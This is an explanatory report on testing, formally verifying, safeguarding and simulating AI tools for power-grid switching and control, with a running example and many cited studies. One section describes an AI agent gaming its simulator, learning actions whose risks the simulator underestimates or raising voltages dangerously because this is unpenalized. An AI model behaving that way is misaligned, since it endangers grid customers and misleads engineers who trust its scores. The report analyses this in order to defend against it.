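Demands on a grid are rarely independent. A line that overloads on a hot afternoon may do so again twenty minutes later, with nearly the same flows, and a tool that was right the first time will probably be right again. Suppose the 30,000 demands came from 1,500 days with 20 demands each, and that on any given day the tool is either right every time or wrong every time. The company then has only 1,500 independent results, so the upper limit is one in 500. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives bad weather during a flight as an example of conditions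 that can make failures cluster.

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao also calculated that if an assessor sees a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated, their worst-case confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. It falls because tests that are too easy, or a checker that misses every failure, would also produce an endless run of successes. In the extreme case, where results are perfectly correlated, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands has an almost 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length. More tests of the same kind can't settle the doubt, so the assessor has to investigate how the company chose the tests and checked the results.

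The test demands must also resemble those the tool will face. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers had no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Software can behave discontinuously, so correct answers at 90% and 92% of peak load do not guarantee a correct answer at 91%. Checking one tool against a competitor's product is of limited help, because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for another.

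Engineers also have to know whether each answer was right. If their check detects only half of all harmful recommendations, 30,000 apparently clean demands support an upper limit of one harmful recommendation in 5,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe another difficulty, using a monitor that can brake a self-driving car. Once the car has braked, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened. Engineers face the same problem when a control-room operator rejects a recommendation. Salako and Muhammad also show that records that note failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. The company's log should therefore distinguish between overloads,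 breaches of N-1, and voltage on lines where people are working.

Finally, all the results must come from the version the company will use, and a supplier's update breaks this condition. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had completed its 69 million miles and was then updated. They calculated that an assessor who was 99% sure the new version was no worse than the old one would still need 19 million miles from the new version.

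### Storms and multiple outages

An archive of ordinary demands provides the least evidence about how the tool will perform on the days when it matters most. A storm can disconnect several lines within an hour, and an action that would be harmless on a quiet day may then overload one of the remaining lines. Sensors and communications are also more likely to fail in a storm, and operators have less time to question a recommendation.

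Each of these situations is rare, but there are many of them. A network with 500 lines can lose one line in 500 ways and three lines in about 20.7 million. The company's archive can contain only a tiny fraction of these situations, and the AI model probably saw few similar cases in training.

In the running example, days with three lines out produce 1% of demands, so a test of 30,000 demands contains only about 300 from such days. If the tool gets all 300 right, the upper limit on its failure rate for those days is one in 100. To show a limit of one in 10,000 for those days, the company would have to collect three million demands, which would take about 410 years. It could instead test a larger share of difficult cases, but its archive gains only about 73 of them a year. The rest would have to come from simulators or other companies' grids, and the company would need to show that those cases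 resemble its own.

Even so, separate figures for each type of situation are better than a single average. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-related machine learning, estimates the probability of failure this way. A control room could do the same for ordinary days, days with several lines out and storms. It might then find good evidence that the tool is reliable on ordinary days but almost none for storms, which would be a reason to turn the tool off when a storm approaches.

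### Models that do well on average

Recent experiments on models of power systems show that performance can change quickly outside familiar conditions, and some of this variation appears even in routine forecasting. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) tested a model trained to predict load in California from past load and weather. Its average error 24 hours ahead was 3.68%, which hardly changed when the training was repeated from different random starting points. But the error was higher for smaller utilities, where load is more volatile, so a small utility should not rely on the average.

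*A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (2026) describes a failure in a system that improves its forecasts by finding similar periods in a building's history and using what happened next. In August 2019, the load of one university building dropped. The system predicted a recovery because load had recovered in the past periods it found, but the load stayed low for the whole 18-hour forecast. The researchers had chosen the system's settings using data without such a long period of low load.

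The experiment closest to the switching tool's task concerns optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest output for each power station without breaking the network's limits. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) trained models on a standard test network with 118 nodes, then changed the loads without retraining them. When loads varied more than in training, the models' errors, limit violations and excess costs typically grew about threefold in a simplified version of the problem and twofold in the full version. A general increase in load made every measure even worse. Several models were trained with methods meant to teach them the network's physical limits, but under the increased load they broke those limits about as badly as an ordinary neural network. Only two methods kept violations low, and both did so through extra calculation each time they ran.

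A threefold increase in a tiny error may be harmless, and the researchers chose how far to shift the loads, so these ratios don't predict what would happen on a particular grid. The result about physical limits is more worrying for a buyer, because a supplier may cite "physics-informed" training as a reason to trust a model under stress.

Studies of fast changes on the grid, which matter for stability, show a similar loss of accuracy. *A Unified Mamba–MoE Surrogate for Closed-Loop Simulation and Measurement-Window Forecasting* (2026) tests a learned model of an inverter, a device that connects equipment such as solar panels and batteries to the grid. The model's error in forecasting one of the currents was 0.23% when researchers doubled the measurement noise, but 4.10%, almost 18 times as high, when they randomly removed 20% of the sensor readings. A company that had tested only noisy data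 would have badly underestimated the error from missing readings, which are likely in a storm. *Identifiability-Guided Composite Load Modeling of AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a milder loss. Its model explained 93.5% of the variation in a data centre's response to shallow voltage dips like those in training. It was less accurate outside that range, but still much more accurate than purely neural models.

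Deliberate manipulation is a different problem, because an attacker chooses the inputs. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines attacks on the load forecasts that operators use to reconnect customers after a blackout. By changing outside data, such as weather data, an attacker could lead operators to a restoration plan that the grid can't carry out. The 3/n rule doesn't measure this risk, because an attacker can deliberately cause an input that would occur by chance only once in a billion demands.

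Language models add another source of error because they can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A test that asks each question only once cannot detect this. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time, it has only a 59% chance of answering correctly five times in a row. An operator who faces the same overload on five afternoons needs five correct answers, so a company testing such a tool should ask each question repeatedly and vary its wording.

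### Can other software be fully tested?

Ofgem says AI systems "cannot be fully tested" because they depend on training data, perform complex tasks and can receive a very large range of unstructured inputs. It says non-AI systems, by contrast, "may be fully tested and explained".

The statement about AI is reasonable for a tool like the one in the example, but the contrast is misleading. A conventional program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take some 10^22 years. The two papers from 1993 concerned ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. What makes full testing possible is a small number of inputs. A control circuit with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 combinations, and an engineer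 can test all of them whether the circuit contains simple logic or a neural network. (The circuit must also have no memory of earlier inputs.)

The 3/n rule is the same for conventional and AI software because it does not depend on how the system works inside. But engineers can also read a conventional program, compare it with a written specification and sometimes prove that parts of it are correct. For a very simple program, they may even have good reason to think that it contains no faults. Salako and Zhao show that this possibility matters, because an assessor who gives a protection system a 70% chance of being free of faults does not lose confidence as clean tests accumulate, even if they doubt that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao do not think anyone can expect the machine learning in a self-driving car to be free of faults, and the same probably applies to the switching tool.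 An AI tool may therefore need many more tests than a simple conventional program to support the same claim.

Ofgem's contrast could also lead a company to trust its conventional software too much. In the example, the power-flow program has to block the tool's harmful recommendations, and it too has a vast range of possible inputs. The company should ask how often that program wrongly approves an action, particularly with three lines out, and how many such cases anyone has tested.

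## What can mathematical proof and hard limits guarantee?

Tests of rare failures leave doubt because engineers can try only a sample of the possible inputs. Formal verification removes the sampling. A program called a verifier tries to prove that a neural network has a stated property for every input in a defined region:

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies C

Here x is the input, X is the region, f(x) is the network's output and C is a constraint, such as a line limit.

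### A proof for one neuron

Take the three-line network again, keep the load at C fixed at 210 megawatts, and suppose that town B has a small power station. B's load is x, which varies between 60 and 90 megawatts. A neural network with a single neuron sets the station's output:

g = max(0, 2x − 152)

The neuron is off at low loads and switches on at 76. The flow from A to B is ⅔(x − g) + 70, and the limit is still 120.

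An engineer who tests loads from 60 to 90 in steps of 5 finds no overload. A verifier checks the neuron's two states separately. While the neuron is off, the flow is ⅔x + 70, which reaches 120.7 at a load of 76. Once it is on, the flow falls as the load rises. Any load between 75 and 77 therefore overloads the line, so the property is false, and all seven tests missed this. Changing 152 to 150 fixes the network. The neuron then switches on at 75, where the flow is exactly 120, and the flow is lower at every other load in the region.

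The number of cases grows quickly with the number of neurons. A network of 150 neurons has about 10^45 combinations of on and off, so verifiers calculate bounds that cover many combinations at once. In the example, combining the highest load, 90, with the lowest output, 0, gives a crude upper bound of 130 on the flow. This bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 120, so the verifier splits the region into parts and calculates tighter bounds for each. It stops when it has proved the property, found an input that violates it, or run out of time. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", and the bound may be far above the real worst case.

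### Worst cases on test grids

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) introduced these methods to power systems. It used neural networks that classified grid states as safe or unsafe, on test grids of 9, 14 and 162 nodes, or buses (points where lines, generators and loads connect). The verifier could prove that a network's answer stayed the same for every state within some distance of a known one. This proves the answer is consistent, but to conclude that it is also correct, an engineer has to know that all those states are safe.

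*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) calculated how badly a neural network could break a grid's limits. The networks were trained on a simplified version of optimal power flow, for grids of up to 300 nodes, with each load varying between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On the 118-node grid, the worst line overload in 100,000 samples was 15.6 megawatts, but the proven worst case was 510.8 megawatts. Across all the grids, proven violations were on average 6.7 times the worst ones in the samples. For the 57-node grid, the paper proved that no combination of loads in this range would lead the network to overload a line. The calculations took about five minutes per network on a laptop.

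To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of the 56% of neurons that had never switched in any sample. Strictly, this makes the proof depend on the samples, because an untested input might switch one of those neurons.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the region, where random samples of a hundred or so loads almost never fall. Some of these inputs may be unrealistic, such as one town at 60% of its maximum load while its neighbour is at 100%, so a large proven violation doesn't show that the network is dangerous in practice. A practical remedy is to train the network on a wider range of loads than it will face. On three of the grids, cutting eight percentage points from each end of the range reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

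Later work, such as *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024), aims to make exact worst-case calculations practical for large grids. The full version of optimal power flow, which includes voltage, is harder to verify than the simplified one. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) calculated guaranteed bounds on violations of all its operating limits, on grids of 57 to 793 nodes, and trained networks to make those bounds smaller. The bounds ruled out line overloads only on the 57-node grid. On the 793-node grid, the training reduced the bound on voltage violations from 53 times the normal voltage, which is physically absurd, to 35% of it. The worst violation in 5,000 test cases was 5%, so the true worst case is between 5% and 35%, and even 5% beyond the limit could matter to an operator. Training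 for smaller bounds took 28 hours on this grid, compared with 20 hours without that goal.

Neural network width is another obstacle, because the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of neurons per layer, as Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*. Their networks with 50 neurons per layer matched or beat the cost accuracy of networks with 472, but they didn't run a verifier on the smaller networks. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) offers weaker evidence. It combines proofs for small grids with tests on medium-sized ones, and describes a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized grids as "almost assured". Until someone proves the property for those grids, the claim that it holds there is still a prediction, even if the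 proofs for small grids succeeded.

*Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the switching tool. The researchers took neural networks that chose which lines to turn off to reduce wildfire risk, and searched for the inputs that would force operators to disconnect the most customers. On grids of 14, 24 and 118 nodes, the search took between 1 and 31 seconds and always found a worse case than 100 random samples did. With the largest network on the 24-node grid, the loss of load it found was 2.6 times as great as the worst in the random samples. On the 14-node grid, the worst case combined high active load with low reactive load, which the researchers found counterintuitive, so an engineer choosing tests by hand might well have missed it. However, the method gives only a lower bound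 on the worst case, so it can show that a switching network is bad but not that one is good.

### What a proof assumes

Within the region it covers, a proof rules out all failures, so it is stronger than the safety claim for the switching tool, which allows one failure in 10,000 demands. The remaining risk is that one of the proof's assumptions is false. If an assumption fails unnoticed on one demand in 1,000, the proof alone can't support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

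A proof may establish the wrong property. In the three-line network, a verifier could prove that opening B–C never overloads a line, but the action would still remove B's second supply route. A similar problem affects the neural networks that Giraud and colleagues verified. These predict the voltage at every node, which lets a verifier check all the limits, but the predicted state doesn't exactly supply the actual loads. On the 793-node grid, the specially trained network matched 98.7% of active load across the whole system but only 84.9% when the researchers measured each load separately. A prediction can therefore satisfy every limit while describing a state the grid can't be in. The other design they tested predicts only generator settings and leaves the rest to a power-flow program. It balances the power exactly, but their verifier couldn't extend its analysis through that program to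 the line flows.

The grid model may also be wrong. If the true rating of line A–B is 110 megawatts, the line overheats even though the one-neuron proof is mathematically valid.

Inputs may leave the region that a proof covers. The one-neuron proof holds only while C's load is 210. If C's load rises to 225, the flow to B reaches 125 megawatts at a load of 75. A simple program can check each input and turn the AI off when one falls outside the region, but only if somebody has listed every quantity that the proof held fixed. *LEVIS* (Chehade) searches for large regions in which a network is provably correct, and power flow is one of its applications. A company could use such a region to set the operating conditions, instead of choosing them first and then seeking a proof, as is usual.

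Finally, the proof may not apply to the code that runs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) explains that rounding can change the verdict on inputs very close to a limit, even with the same network. Engineers can reduce this problem by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 119 megawatts instead of 120.

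Verifiers have faults too. In the competition's main track, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which Giraud and colleagues also used, solved 3,164 problems and had one such result. The organisers want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that attackers could exploit errors in earlier programs that certify a network's answers, so they wrote their own and proved its code correct.

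### Safeguards around an unproved AI

A company can instead leave the AI unproved and restrict the effects of its mistakes, for example by forcing its output within limits. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes networks with a final "repair" step that turns a prediction into one that satisfies the constraints. The simplest repair is to replace any value above its limit with the limit. This works for a generator, because operators can set its output, but not for line flows, which follow from physics. When Khandelwal and colleagues clipped their network's outputs, this necessarily removed all limit violations, but the average error in the power balance fell only from 0.049 to 0.040 per unit, which is about 4 megawatts on the usual scale for that grid.

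The switching tool's output is an action, so the safeguards have to accept or reject it:

- An input check turns the tool off outside its operating conditions.
- An action check rejects any operation of a breaker that a work permit covers, and limits how many lines the tool may have open at once.
- A power-flow program calculates the result of the action, then removes each component in turn to check N-1.
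- In the later version, a simple backup controller takes over if the tool fails or the checks reject its action.
- Protective relays disconnect equipment if a dangerous current flows anyway.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that monitoring and fallback should be part of an AI system's design, and notes that grids already have alarms and protection logic. Sheh and Stanley likewise say that redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers make autonomous machines more trustworthy.

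A backup controller has to take over while it can still fix the problem. Suppose a line can carry a 10% overload for 15 minutes, and the backup relieves overloads by changing the output of power stations, which takes 10 minutes. The backup must then take over within 5 minutes of the overload starting. Engineers can test a backup rule this simple far more thoroughly than the AI, but they also have to check that the power stations have enough spare capacity to make the changes it calls for.

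Safeguards can't support the original safety claim, which counts blocked recommendations too, but they can support a second claim about harmful actions that reach the grid. Suppose the tool gives a harmful recommendation on at most one demand in 100, and the power-flow check misses at most one in 1,000 of those. A harmful action then gets through on at most one demand in 100,000. Showing this directly would take about 300,000 clean demands, or 41 years at 20 a day. Showing the two parts separately takes about 300 clean demands for the tool and 3,000 harmful actions for the check, all of which it must block. Engineers don't have to wait for the harmful actions, because they can invent them and feed them to the program. (If each part has 95% confidence, the combination has at least 90%.)

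The saving depends on the invented actions being as hard to catch as the tool's real mistakes.

### Where safeguards fail

Bad shared data is the most obvious way for that assumption to fail. Suppose 5% of the tool's harmful recommendations come from a wrong line rating or breaker position in the network model. The power-flow program uses the same model and approves them all, so harmful actions get through on about one demand in 2,000 instead of one in 100,000. Better power-flow software wouldn't help. A relay measures the current itself, so it doesn't depend on the control room's data, unless engineers calculated its settings from the same wrong rating. The company can also compare the measured flows after each action with the predicted flows and reverse the action if they differ too much. This can reveal a wrong breaker position, but not a wrong rating, because the flows would still match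 the prediction.

Checks of single actions can also miss a harmful sequence. The tool might open three lines, an hour apart, and each action might pass every check at the load of that hour. Two hours after the last action, the load has risen and operators need all three lines back. But they can't safely close a breaker if the voltages on its two sides are too far out of phase, and opening other lines can increase that difference. To catch this, the power-flow program has to test the planned configuration against the forecast for the next few hours and check whether operators could close the lines again.

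Rejecting an action can also do harm. A train can usually stop when its controller fails, but a grid with an overloaded line has no such safe state, because the line keeps heating up. If a relay then disconnects the line, the relay has worked correctly, but a chain of trips may already have started. A power-flow program can also fail to find a solution. *GridSFM* (2026), which tests AI settings by running a power flow on each, calculates violations only for the cases that converge. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a control room has to treat an unsolved case as a rejection and have another action ready.

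### Choosing for the switching tool

A proof for the whole tool looks infeasible. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed layout of lines, but the tool is meant to change the layout. A grid of 500 lines with up to three out of service has about 20.8 million possible layouts. At five minutes each, separate proofs would take one laptop about 200 years. A thousand computers could finish in about ten weeks, but they would have to start again after the supplier's next update, and the supplier would have to share its model's internal details each time. *NNV3* (2026) extends verification to neural networks that take the grid's layout into account, which may eventually reduce the number of separate proofs.

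The power-flow check is much easier because it covers only the grid's current state. With three recommendations and 500 possible line losses, it needs about 1,500 calculations per demand. At a hundredth of a second each, these take 15 seconds, which is short enough for an operator to wait. For the advisory version, the company gets more from checking each recommendation than from trying to prove the AI safe, provided that it also tests the power-flow program and the data it uses.

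Proof is still useful for the simplest safeguards. One such safeguard is the rule that the tool may never operate a breaker under a work permit. For each breaker, the rule depends only on whether a permit is open and whether the tool has sent a command, so engineers can prove that it holds by checking all four combinations. The proof can't ensure that somebody entered the permit.

Rejecting an action is more serious in the later version, because no operator is already considering another one. At 288 demands a day, a check that rejected 1% of actions would call on the backup controller about three times a day. If rejections are concentrated on days with three lines out, the backup would be needed when the power stations have the least room to respond. The company therefore has to test the backup on those days in particular and measure how often it leaves an overload in place.

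## What can simulation show about a real grid?

The transmission company needs to know how the switching tool and its backup perform with three lines out, but such days are rare and the company can't disconnect lines to create more. Developers have the same problem in training. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) notes that a program can't learn by trial and error on a physical network, so it has to learn in a simulator. A simulator can supply a million difficult demands in a few hours. But each result describes the simulated grid, so somebody has to argue that the real one would behave the same way.

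### What simulators compute

A power-flow program calculates a single steady state. It takes the output of each power station, the load in each town and the lines in service, and finds the voltages at which the power entering every node equals the power leaving it. It then uses these voltages to calculate the flow on each line. The program that checks the switching tool's recommendations does this calculation, so it can show the steady state after a switch but not whether the grid would reach it.

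A dynamic simulation models the seconds after a disturbance in steps of a few milliseconds, including how turbines speed up or slow down and how controllers respond. To save computing time, it usually treats voltage and current as smooth waves at about 50 or 60 hertz and tracks only their size and timing. An electromagnetic simulation calculates the waveform itself, typically in steps of 50 microseconds or less. This takes so much computing that engineers usually apply it to only part of a grid.

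A digital twin is a model of one particular grid that live measurements keep up to date. If a line goes out for maintenance, the twin soon shows it as out. These updates prevent errors caused by outdated data, but the twin still relies on one of the calculations above, so a twin built on power flow can't show an oscillation.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real device, such as a protective relay, to a simulator running in real time. The simulator supplies the voltages and currents the device would measure during a fault, and the device's response feeds back into the simulation. The engineers don't need a model of the device, but the grid around it is still a model.

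### Three ways to be wrong

A simulator can solve its equations incorrectly. Its equations can fail to match the grid. Or its scenarios can leave out what later happens.

Engineers can check the solution by running a case with a known answer. In the three-line network, the flow from A to B is 130 megawatts, so a program that gives 125 has a fault. For larger grids, they can compare two programs that solve the same equations, or halve the time step and see whether the result changes. These checks take little effort and can provide very strong evidence.

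Measurements are needed to check whether the equations match the grid. Suppose the line from A to B resists the flow of power 20% less than the model assumes. The true flow is then 139 megawatts, but a program that solves its equations perfectly will still give 130. A meter on the line would reveal the error, unless B–C was open at the time. Each town would then have only one supply route, and the flow from A to B would be 90 megawatts whatever the line's resistance. A model can therefore agree with thousands of measurements and still be wrong about behaviour that none of them captured.

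Texas RE (2025), which oversees reliability standards for the Texas grid, distinguishes verifying a model from validating it. Verification compares the model with documents on the equipment's design and settings. Validation compares simulated results with measurements, so it can also reveal errors in the documents.

The best evidence of whether the scenarios are broad enough is the company's history of disturbances. Engineers can take the scenarios they would have written five years ago and count how many of the disturbances since then those scenarios included. A low count shows that the scenarios were too narrow, but a high count can't rule out a new kind of event. Neither can a million simulated demands without a failure, if the simulator can't produce that kind of event.

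### Disturbances that the models missed

Several large disturbances, none caused by AI, have shown how much grid models can differ from the real grid. Many involved the inverters of solar farms, wind farms and batteries. On 4 June 2022 a fault at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, led solar farms to cut their output by 1,711 megawatts, according to NERC's investigation. No fault had occurred at the solar farms themselves. A similar but smaller event had happened near Odessa a year earlier.

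The inverters cut their output because their controls and protection settings responded to a brief voltage disturbance. Planning models had represented the plants as staying connected, but some of the models had the wrong settings and others left out the relevant protection. Correcting the settings would not have been enough, because some of this protection responds to changes within a single cycle of the waveform, which an ordinary dynamic simulation doesn't calculate. An N-1 check has the same weakness if it removes the gas-fired station and assumes that every solar farm keeps running.

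Odessa was part of a pattern. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025), an alert at its highest level, reports more than 15,000 megawatts of unexpected generation loss in major events since 2016. Planning processes did not predict these events, and NERC's studies could not reproduce them. The failure to reproduce them is more worrying, because by then engineers knew what had happened.

NERC asked for details of inverter models in June 2024, but so few companies replied that it extended the deadline by two months, according to its *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report*. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* reports that the analysis of ten major events found that the models submitted for grid studies did not reflect how plants behaved in the field. Many owners also lacked current information on their own inverters, and only 7% submitted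 both a standard model and a manufacturer's model, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date*. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficincies*, a summary from another regional body, attributes many of the problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, had already ordered new standards on data sharing and model validation in *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), with a deadline of 4 November 2026.

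The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had a different cause. The final report of the expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, was published in 2026. It describes a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generation. As the voltage rose, power stations disconnected, which raised the voltage further and caused more stations to disconnect. The final cascade took less than a minute.

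The event showed how much a grid study depends on its assumptions about voltage control. Many Spanish renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between the power they delivered and their reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that raises or lowers voltage. They therefore did not counteract the rising voltage. A power-flow model that assumes every generator controls its voltage as required would make the grid look safer than it was. A tool that checks only for overloaded lines could also miss the danger, because overloads did not drive this cascade.

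### Learning to Run a Power Network

The best-known tests of AI for grid operation come from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. Most leading entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program (an "agent") tries actions in a simulator and learns from the score it receives. The first round used a network of 14 substations. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the much harder 2020 round.

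Each agent had to run a simulated grid for a week, in 2,016 steps of five minutes. At each step it could switch connections, which was cheap, or change power stations' output, which was expensive. Lines disconnected if they stayed overloaded for too long, and the run ended if any customer lost supply. In one track, an opponent also disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy varied. An agent scored 0 if it did no better than a program that took no action, 80 if it completed the week, and up to 100 if it also reduced costs.

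A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 against the opponent and 51.06 with varying renewables. In the first track, every agent failed to complete the same 9 of the 24 test weeks, almost all in winter, when load was high. In the second, every agent failed to complete the same 7 weeks, all with about 27% or 32% renewable energy. The 32% share was slightly above the range in the training data. Another team had fitted its agent too closely to the practice data, so it scored ten points lower on the final test than on that data.

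Learning only partly explains these agents' performance. The runner-up in the second track used no machine learning. It simulated actions from an ordered list of 200 and scored 49.32, less than two points behind the winner. All the top ten teams in both tracks tested actions in the simulator before taking them.

The winner of the 2022 competition used a method based on AlphaZero, a board-game program that searches possible sequences of moves. The competition's grid had 118 substations, 186 lines and more than 70,000 possible switching actions, according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025). *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, calls a grid of 118 substations "real-size". *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of French, British and German grid operators, says real systems can have hundreds to thousands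 of nodes.

RL2Grid is a benchmark that extends the task from a week to a month. On the 14-node grid, the best agent kept the power on for an average of 99% of the month. On the 118-node grids, no agent in the main results managed more than 28%. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard algorithms and limited training to 48 hours, so specialised agents could probably do better. On the 14-node grid, a rule that made one algorithm do nothing while every line was below 95% of its limit raised that algorithm's survival from 74% to 99%.

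The latest high score is also for the small grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that an AlphaZero-style agent survived for an average of 98.43% of a 28-day run, compared with 10.5% for a program that did nothing. The paper describes the benchmark as effectively solved. The figure is somewhat optimistic because it averages the best points of four training runs. Even if it is accurate, this record would be a serious problem on a real grid. If failed 28-day runs ended halfway through on average, about one run in 32 would end in a blackout, or roughly one blackout every two and a half years.

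Unexpected line outages make the task harder, even on a small grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports tests in which an agent without a safety check failed within 50 steps, or about four hours, when a line was forced out.

Simulation results that show no loss of performance also have limits. *FLARE* (2026) tested five fairly small language models on restoring supply to a local network. Changes in layout, local generation and load had no consistent effect on performance, but the paper warns that this does not prove the models are robust to other changes. Its simulator also assumed equal load on all three phases of the supply, which is often untrue of local networks.

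The simulator behind the competitions and RL2Grid leaves out a lot too. It calculates one power flow for each five-minute step, so the cascade in Spain and Portugal would have fitted between two steps. Marchesini and colleagues point out that the load and generation data are synthetic, that random line failures replace a full N-1 check, and that real operators can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar (the conductors that join lines inside a substation). Real operators would also try to prevent an overload from lasting long enough to disconnect a line.

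Voltage is a particularly important omission. Marot and colleagues describe penalties for overloads and lost supply, but none for high voltage. This may help explain why Zetto and colleagues' agent learned fastest when it received only the line loads. They suggest that the extra data distracted it, but an agent also has little reason to use voltage data if it is never penalized for high voltage. They cite the Iberian blackout as an example of what congested lines can cause. The expert panel traced that cascade to rising voltage, so an agent could score 100% on the benchmark without learning anything about preventing that blackout.

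### How a tool can exploit a simulator's errors

A tool that searches for the best action also tends to select actions whose risks the simulator underestimates. Suppose the tool compares 1,000 switching actions, each of which would really leave the most heavily loaded line at 102% of its limit. The simulator's prediction errors average zero, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The tool recommends the action with the lowest predicted load. If the errors are independent, that prediction will be about 92% on average, so the recommended action will seem to leave a comfortable margin but will actually overload the line.

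If engineers test the recommendation in the same simulator, they get 92% again. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen actions against the real grid would not reveal the problem either, because the errors would average out and the problem lies in the action the tool selected. In practice, the gap will often be smaller than ten points, because similar actions tend to have similar errors and some actions really are better than others.

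Training can make the effects of simulator errors worse. If the simulator always underestimates the flow after a certain switch, the agent will score well whenever it uses that switch and will learn to use it more often. If the simulator ignores voltage, the agent can likewise learn to relieve overloads by raising voltages to dangerous levels, because it still gets a high score.

A safety check that uses the same simulator can't remove this error. Malik's system simulates each proposed action one step ahead and replaces any that would break a limit. Safety is independent of the quality of the agent's training, as he describes it, only to the extent that the simulation is accurate and looks far enough ahead. In his tests, the simulator also served as the grid, so the check had an unusually accurate model. Even then, some runs under normal conditions ended early. The average run lasted 187.6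 out of 200 steps with the check and 164.3 without it. On a real grid, the simulator's errors would add to the failures.

### Ways to expose the errors

The company can run the tool's recommendations through a second simulator. In the example above, a second simulator with independent errors would put the recommended action at about 102% on average, and the ten-point disagreement would be easy to notice. According to Marot and colleagues, the competition software can work with different power-flow programs, including industrial ones, so developers could make this comparison fairly easily.

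A second power-flow program won't reveal a wrong line rating if both programs use the same network model, and it won't reveal an inverter that disconnects during a fault. The company therefore needs at least some tests in a dynamic or electromagnetic simulation, with data from a separate source where possible. These tests take longer, so engineers can reserve them for the actions the tool recommends most often and those with the smallest margins.

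Engineers can also replay recorded events. They set the simulator to the state of the grid just before a disturbance, apply the same fault and compare the result with the measurements. A model of the Texas grid, for example, should be able to reproduce the loss of solar output in the Odessa disturbance. It is best to keep some events back while adjusting the model, because engineers can often make it fit one event by changing settings unrelated to the cause.

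Neither a recording nor shadow mode (running the tool on live data without acting on its output) can show what would have followed an action nobody took. Engineers have to simulate that action, so they first need evidence that the simulator predicts the effects of such actions well.

Replays can provide that evidence by establishing an error margin for the simulator. If engineers replay 59 randomly chosen switching actions and the simulator never underestimates the load on the most heavily loaded line by more than four percentage points, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives them 95% confidence that larger underestimates would occur in no more than 5% of similar actions. They could then treat any simulated load above 96% of a line's limit as a failure.

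But operators chose these actions, and the tool may favour actions with larger simulation errors, so the company should measure the margin again on the tool's own recommendations once operators have carried some out. A margin also covers only quantities that the simulator calculates, so four percentage points on each line would not have accounted for the loss of 1,711 megawatts of solar output.

### Ofgem's AI sandbox

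British energy companies may soon be able to test AI tools in an environment that their regulator oversees. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), published on 3 June, announced a 12-month pilot of an AI technical sandbox. Selected companies will test specific uses of AI with agreed data and criteria, separately from live systems. The transmission company in the example could apply with its supplier as a partner, but the supplier could not lead the application.

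Ofgem planned to publish guidance in autumn 2026, open applications in late autumn and begin testing in early 2027. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have announced that applications are open, and no company was due to have started testing. Energy UK (2026), a trade association, had argued that 12 months was too long for a first pilot and suggested four 12-week rounds on different themes. Ofgem kept the 12-month length but said it might run more than one round in that time. It expects to publish the lessons by the end of 2027.

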